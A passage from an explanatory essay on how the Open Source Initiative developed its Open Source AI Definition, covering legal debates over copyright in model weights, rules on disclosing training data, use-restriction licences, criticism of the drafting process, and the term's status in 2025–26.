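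In June the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule cannot take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to use the existing rules.

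Even if adopted, Rule 707 would give Kit Walsh only part of what she wanted. It would not have helped Anderson, because Rule 702 already applied when the founder of Cybergenetics testified as an expert. It also requires a result to be reliable, while she wanted people to have a rational explanation of it. Some commenters argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough to prove reliability, and a system could pass those even if no one could explain its output.

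### The First Amendment

Villa challenged Kit Walsh on EFF's history. He said that software had gone essentially unregulated and that machine learning would end that period. He had let his EFF membership lapse after many years, partly over ideological differences. EFF had been "the free speech wing of the free speech movement" and had resisted regulation of software. He didn't think this was wrong at the time, but wondered whether the balance was changing.

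Kit Walsh questioned the premise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) constantly deals with people who cannot publish their software because of export controls or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts tools for breaking digital locks. It also sees many proposals to regulate new technologies so early that they would prevent good software along with the bad.

She said that EFF still believes the First Amendment protects software, but that the protection "isn't an absolute". A government that wants to stop people from distributing code must first weigh the need for the rule and look for less restrictive means. Privacy is an equally fundamental right and may sometimes outweigh the freedom to distribute information.

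Her answer mostly restated EFF's position, but it fits her other proposals well. If a city forbids its police to use face recognition, programmers can still publish face-recognition code. The harder case is a law against publishing a model that private users might misuse, and she didn't say what the right balance would be there.

### Model cards and the printing press

A model card is a standard form in which developers describe a model, including its strengths and limitations. Villa, passing on a point from Muñoz Ferrandis, said model cards might matter much more than licences, because a licence can only set limits while a card helps people make informed decisions. Kit Walsh agreed that cards are useful for developers who want others to know when a tool is reliable. But she thought making them mandatory would not be enough, because some vendors profit from preventing scrutiny.

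She wanted the law to change that commercial interest. It could bar vendors from selling to government if their products work in a certain way, or forbid using a product for a particular purpose. Kat Walsh likewise thought that anyone selling software that restricts people's rights should have to open it to inspection as "the price of entry". Open source developers could easily comply, since their code is already public, but a company like Cybergenetics would have to reveal code it has fought to keep secret.

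Kit Walsh also distinguished between governing what goes into a technology, how people create it and how they use it, and said the law could validly intervene at all three points. The privacy of people in training data falls under the first, and neither licences nor contracts can waive it for them. Most of her examples concerned use, particularly by the state.

The panel worried most about regulation of creation. Muñoz Ferrandis expected the EU's AI Act to lead to technical standards of 200 to 250 pages, and Villa said such a document was "sort of the end of open". Kat Walsh warned that large companies often capture standard-setting, so that only they can meet the resulting standards. She still wanted controls on the social effects of AI.

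Kit Walsh took up this warning in her closing remarks. Villa had just compared AI to the printing press, which he called incredibly good for society but also blamed for a century of bloody warfare. Walsh focused instead on how authorities in many places had reacted to the press by restricting who could use it, which she said was how copyright began. She mentioned fifteenth-century Venice and the Statute of Anne, the British copyright law of 1710.

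The statute is an awkward example because it came after Parliament had let press licensing lapse, and it gave authors rights that the London printers' guild had kept for its members. The older licensing system fits Walsh's warning better because it limited printing to a small group whom the Crown could supervise. She feared that badly designed AI rules would likewise reserve the technology for "the already most powerful actors".

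## How did the series feed into the Open Source AI Definition?

In its February 2023 report on the podcasts and panels, OSI named three priorities: open datasets, regulatory guardrails, and legal frameworks for ethical AI. It quoted Kit Walsh once, on bias, privacy and explainability, but left out her remarks on copyright. Mo Zhou, who sent Debian's developers a link to the report, described it as a summary of people's discussions.

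In its final report on the process, the Open Source Initiative names 21 experts from the 2022 podcasts and panels, including Kit Walsh. It again gives the limits of software licensing as the main lesson of that phase, but doesn't credit anyone with it. The lesson didn't settle what to use in place of licences, and OSI's speakers and drafters worked on that problem for the next two years.

### The 2023 webinars

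Several speakers in the autumn 2023 webinars addressed the legal problem. The Open Source Initiative's *Copyright* summarises a talk in which McCoy Smith, an open source lawyer, asked whether any form of intellectual property could keep AI open as copyright licences do for code. He thought the law was least settled on what happens between a model's input and its output, which includes the weights. As alternatives, he suggested legislation, contracts and public pledges, in which a developer promises that anyone may use the work.

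Mary Hardy, a lawyer at Microsoft, found that existing licences such as the GPL are ambiguous about which form of a model a developer would prefer to modify. She also doubted that new licences would help, since they might be incompatible with the old ones. According to the Open Source Initiative's report on the webinars, Ivo Emanuilov and Jutta Suksi called open source AI a "misnomer" and proposed that developers disclose the recipe for making a model. The final Definition takes a similar approach.

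Tarunima Prabhakar and Siddharth Manohar described a case where the builders of an open model had good reasons to withhold data. Their project, Uli, detects gendered abuse in Indian languages, using examples of abuse that activists and researchers had labelled. The team made both the data and the model open in the first release, but was considering limiting the data in later releases.

### Workshops, votes and a deadline

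At the start of 2023, OSI proposed finishing the Definition in 2025, using a drafting process like the one that produced version 3 of the GPL. Its partners thought this was too slow. They worried that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning, or that European regulators would define it without them. One draft of the EU's AI Act already made exceptions for open source AI, "but nobody knows what that means", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Now is the time to define Open Source AI* (2023). OSI's board set a deadline of October 2024. The Act came into force that August, so the Definition arrived too late to settle the Act's wording.

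OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run what it called co-design, in which people who build, use or are affected by a technology help make the decisions. Participants in workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms of free software (to use, study, modify and share it). In early 2024, four groups totaling 32 members examined Meta's language model Llama 2, BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia, and the computer-vision library OpenCV. They voted on which components people would need to exercise the freedoms.

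According to its page on the process, the Open Source Initiative added up the votes for each component and compared each total with the average. Components with more than twice the average were "required", and those with between 1.5 and 2 times the average were "likely required".

Model parameters and the code for training and running a model were classed as required, the code for preparing data as likely required, and training datasets as "maybe required". Model cards, which Villa had thought might matter much more than licences, were classed as "likely not required".

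OSI then put the cut-off just above the datasets, a line it acknowledges was arbitrary. It wanted to test whether a definition without a dataset requirement would let in systems such as Llama, which it considered clearly not open source. It also wanted Pythia to qualify, although Pythia's training dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States. The votes produced the ranking, but OSI's own view of which systems should qualify helped determine the cut-off.

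Volunteers tested the draft on 13 systems in the summer of 2024. Most reviewers could not finish because they couldn't find the necessary documentation. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024.

### Parameters without a required licence

Pamela Chestek raised the problem of copyright in models two months before Kit Walsh did. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 1*, the transcript of her August 2022 podcast, she explained that American copyright requires a human author and some creativity, and that hard work alone is not enough. A programmer makes creative choices in writing the learning software, but the software produces the model by itself. She therefore thought copyright would tend not to cover models.

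Chestek also described the argument she would make for the other side. An editor who collects all of a poet's works has no copyright in the selection, because there was no choice to make. An editor who picks out the sad poems and arranges them by mood may have one. Similarly, a developer could claim that its choice of training data was creative and that the resulting model reflects that choice. Chestek was unsure that this argument would succeed. It seems weak for a model trained on nearly everything a crawler can find, and stronger for one trained on a small, carefully chosen collection.

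Maffulli pointed out that without copyright it might be hard to tell whether something was open source. Chestek answered that the absence of copyright might even be "a great outcome" for open source, since copyleft existed only to get round copyright in software. But developers would also lose the licence as "an instrument of control for purposes of good".

On the law panel, five days after Kit Walsh's, Chestek again doubted that copyright covered parameters. But she thought applying a licence was safest, because users then know that whoever controls the material permits its use. Danish Contractor, who chaired the Responsible AI Licensing Initiative, said in the Open Source Initiative's *Focusing on legal aspects of AI* that researchers had for years released models under licences on the assumption that copyright applied. Contractor said a ruling against that assumption would turn many of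 the community's arguments "upside down".

The drafters left this question open, though they took several attempts to settle on the wording. In draft 0.0.5, from February 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked only for "legal terms" granting the four freedoms for the system as a whole. A month later, in draft 0.0.6, OSI required a licence for code but listed the terms for parameters as "To be defined in the next phase". In draft 0.0.7.1 it put parameters under "terms compatible with Open Source principles", and in draft 0.0.8 it changed this to "OSD-conformant terms", meaning terms that conform to the Open Source Definition.

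The Open Source Initiative (OSI) introduced the phrase "OSI-approved terms" in *Open Source AI Definition draft v. 0.0.9*, in August 2024. In a footnote, OSI took no position on whether parameters need a licence, or whether anyone can legally control them once they are public. OSI kept the footnote in the first release candidate, in early October, but replaced it in the second with a paragraph in the main text, which stayed unchanged in version 1.0. According to that paragraph, parameters "may be free by their nature", or a licence or other legal instrument may be needed to make them free, and OSI expects the courts to make this clearer.

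The wording suits the doubt that Chestek and Kit Walsh had expressed about whether copyright covers the weights, because a developer can comply either way. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* still requires developers to state explicitly that the parameters are freely available to everyone. A user can rely on that statement without first working out the law, which is close to Chestek's reason for using licences despite the doubt.

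Version 1.0 allows copyleft terms on any component, but if copyright doesn't cover the weights, a developer who wants to impose conditions on their use still needs a contract to enforce them.

### What developers must disclose about data

In version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and Data Information. The Data Information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

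These duties became stricter during drafting. In version 0.0.9, most of the details were only examples of what a developer might supply. The first release candidate required "a detailed description", and the second changed this to "the complete description".

In its answers to common questions, OSI divides training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy, modify and reshare. Developers must share it.
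- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. Developers must say where it is.
- Obtainable data, which others can get from a supplier, possibly for a fee. Developers must say where to get it.
- Unshareable data, such as personal information. Developers must describe it in detail.

The answers go further than the Definition on the first class. Version 1.0 requires a list of publicly available data but does not expressly require developers to publish a dataset. A developer who trained on open data and only linked to it could reasonably claim to comply.

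OSI gives several reasons for letting developers withhold data. Laws that permit training often restrict resharing, so a developer may lawfully train a model on a collection of books it has no right to publish. Fair use and the public domain differ between countries, so a developer who feels safe using some data at home may be unable to assure users abroad that they can safely use it too. Privacy law protects medical records, and some Indigenous communities have their own rules about who may share their knowledge. OSI wants a hospital to be able to read the description of another hospital's data and build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

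This fits with what Kit Walsh told the foundation that wanted to share medical data. The foundation could keep its records under contract, and someone who trained a model on them could still call the model open source. But the Definition does less for someone who, like Walsh, appears in a Flickr photograph. It lets a developer avoid circulating the picture again, and a good description might alert her that the collection was used. It doesn't require the developer to ask her before training on the picture.

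### Freedom to use a system for any purpose

The Definition rules out RAIL licences because its first freedom is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. BLOOM, whose licence Muñoz Ferrandis had helped to draft, would have met the Definition under different licence terms, as would Starcoder2 and Falcon.

Before deciding, OSI discussed whether RAIL licences should count as open source. Villa and Contractor took part in a 2023 webinar on the question, where some speakers wanted a separate term, such as "responsible source", for models with use restrictions. Chestek had already said in her podcast that she could see no way to set a different rule for models than for software, which people can also use "for evil". She called separating good uses from bad ones an insoluble problem, though part of her wished OSI could reject models built on flawed data.

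The early drafts put ethical and responsible development out of scope and treated government regulation as "a separate conversation". OSI now says much the same in its answers. This is compatible with Kit Walsh's preference for constitutional rights and legislation over licence terms. But it also means that police could use a system that meets the Definition for face recognition, a use she opposed outright.

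The Definition does more to meet Walsh's wish for inspection. It lets anyone study an open source AI system, so a defence expert could do so without a protective order. But it binds only developers who want to call their systems open source, and a vendor like Cybergenetics can choose not to.

### How much came from Kit Walsh?

OSI lists Kit Walsh among its experts, and the lesson it drew matches what she said, which suggests that she influenced the definition. But Chestek had made the same argument earlier and in more detail. As an OSI board member, she also had more opportunity to affect the result, although the published drafts don't show who proposed the wording on parameters. Smith spoke about the subject at length after OSI had begun drafting. The definition would probably have needed a clause on uncopyrightable weights even if Walsh had never mentioned them.

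Other speakers from 2022 stayed involved. Zhou joined the Llama 2 group, Contractor joined the BLOOM group, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI joined the Pythia group. Alek Tarkowski drafted a paper on training data for a workshop that OSI held in Paris in October 2024. Kit Walsh is not on any of the published lists of working-group members, reviewers or Paris participants. OSI didn't publish the attendees' names for the three 2023 workshops, so she could have attended one, but nothing suggests that she did.

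EFF is also missing from OSI's list of organisations whose leaders took part and from the endorsers at the launch. Its absence matters because OSI had created a category called "subjects" for people affected by a system they never chose to use, which OSI illustrated with someone refused a loan, and for their advocates. Kit Walsh's work on criminal defendants and benefit claimants fits this category closely. The only institutions that endorsed the Definition as subjects at the launch were the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe.

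### Objections

The most persistent objection is that a model isn't open source unless its training data is public. In an OSI forum thread about draft 0.0.9, a commenter compared weights to a compiled program. If every compiled copy of the database PostgreSQL vanished, the commenter could rebuild it from the source code. Nobody could rebuild a model's weights without both the code and the data, so on this view the draft gave users no real freedom to modify the model.

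OSI replies that training data isn't source code. Programmers write every line of the Linux kernel, and others can reliably rebuild it, but even a model's creators may struggle to get the same result when they repeat its training. Developers also don't necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model, OSI says. It argues that requiring all data to be open would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers could train on everything else.

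This is a good answer for someone who wants to adapt a model by training it a little further, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to remove a bias that comes from the original data. OSI says that outsiders can build on a system "using the same information as the original developers", but if some of the data is unshareable, outsiders get only a description of the records the developers have. They can retrain without those records, as OSI suggests, but they may get a noticeably different model.

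Other critics complained that OSI had chosen the volunteers in a biased way and that the voting results showed no consensus. In September 2024 someone on the forum noticed that members of the Llama 2 group, unlike those in the other groups, had been able to vote -1 on a component. OSI removed the negative votes, counted again and got the same result. It says the vote was only a signal for public discussion, and admits that some people took it for a democratic decision.

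The recount settles the arithmetic, but not the complaint about who voted or the problem of the arbitrary cut-off. Still, there is little sign that the companies got what they wanted. Llama 2 failed its review even though two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group and helped to review the model.

Meta rejected the Definition when it came out, arguing that "there is no single open source AI definition". It defended its licence and acceptable use policy as guardrails against harmful uses, and said it was being cautious about disclosing training data while the laws were still changing. Two months earlier, ZDNET's *We're a big step closer to defining open source AI* (2024) had given Llama 3.1 as an example of a model that its maker called open source when it wasn't. OSI maintains that the Definition doesn't stop anyone from developing AI responsibly. That doesn't fully answer Meta's argument,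 since a developer who puts guardrails in the licence can't call the model open source under the Definition.

### The Definition in 2025 and 2026

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has not replaced version 1.0 of the definition, although a committee was to consider changes every quarter and a report titled "What's next for OSAID" appeared on OSI's forum in September 2025. OSI approves legal terms but doesn't certify individual systems, so a company can call its model open source without anyone's approval.

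In January 2025, OSI and Open Future published *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, the paper that had gone through the Paris workshop. In it, Tarkowski (2025) argued for moving beyond open data to data commons, and for involving people besides AI developers and dataset makers. According to Tarkowski's summary, the paper's six areas for further work include ways for people to signal how others may use their data, trusted bodies to look after it, and compensation. These come closer to addressing Kit Walsh's worry about consent than anything in the Definition. OSI followed the paper with a three-day online event in October 2025, which Maffulli opened with the talk "Data is the key to Open Source AI" (Open Source Initiative, 2025).

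The *AI Openness Report* (2025), written for the AI summit in Paris that February, covers a competing Open Weights Definition and several schemes from other groups that assess the parts of a system separately. One scheme comes from researchers at Radboud University, who presented it in OSI's 2023 webinars. It grades a model on more than ten features, including its data, licence and documentation, so a model can be open in some respects and closed in others.

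Many of the best-known downloadable models are called "open weight", a term that doesn't imply access to the data or training code. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) says Llama 2 was never open source, and traces the three years from its release to that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that rivals the best proprietary ones. Under OSI's rules, "open source weights" would have to come with the Data Information and the code.

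The law has not settled the term either. Kazeeva (2026) argues in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that some provisions of the EU's AI Act undermine the concept of open source. In Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, Heather Meeker, a lawyer who has worked on open source for decades, said that what open source AI means is "actually a very complicated question".
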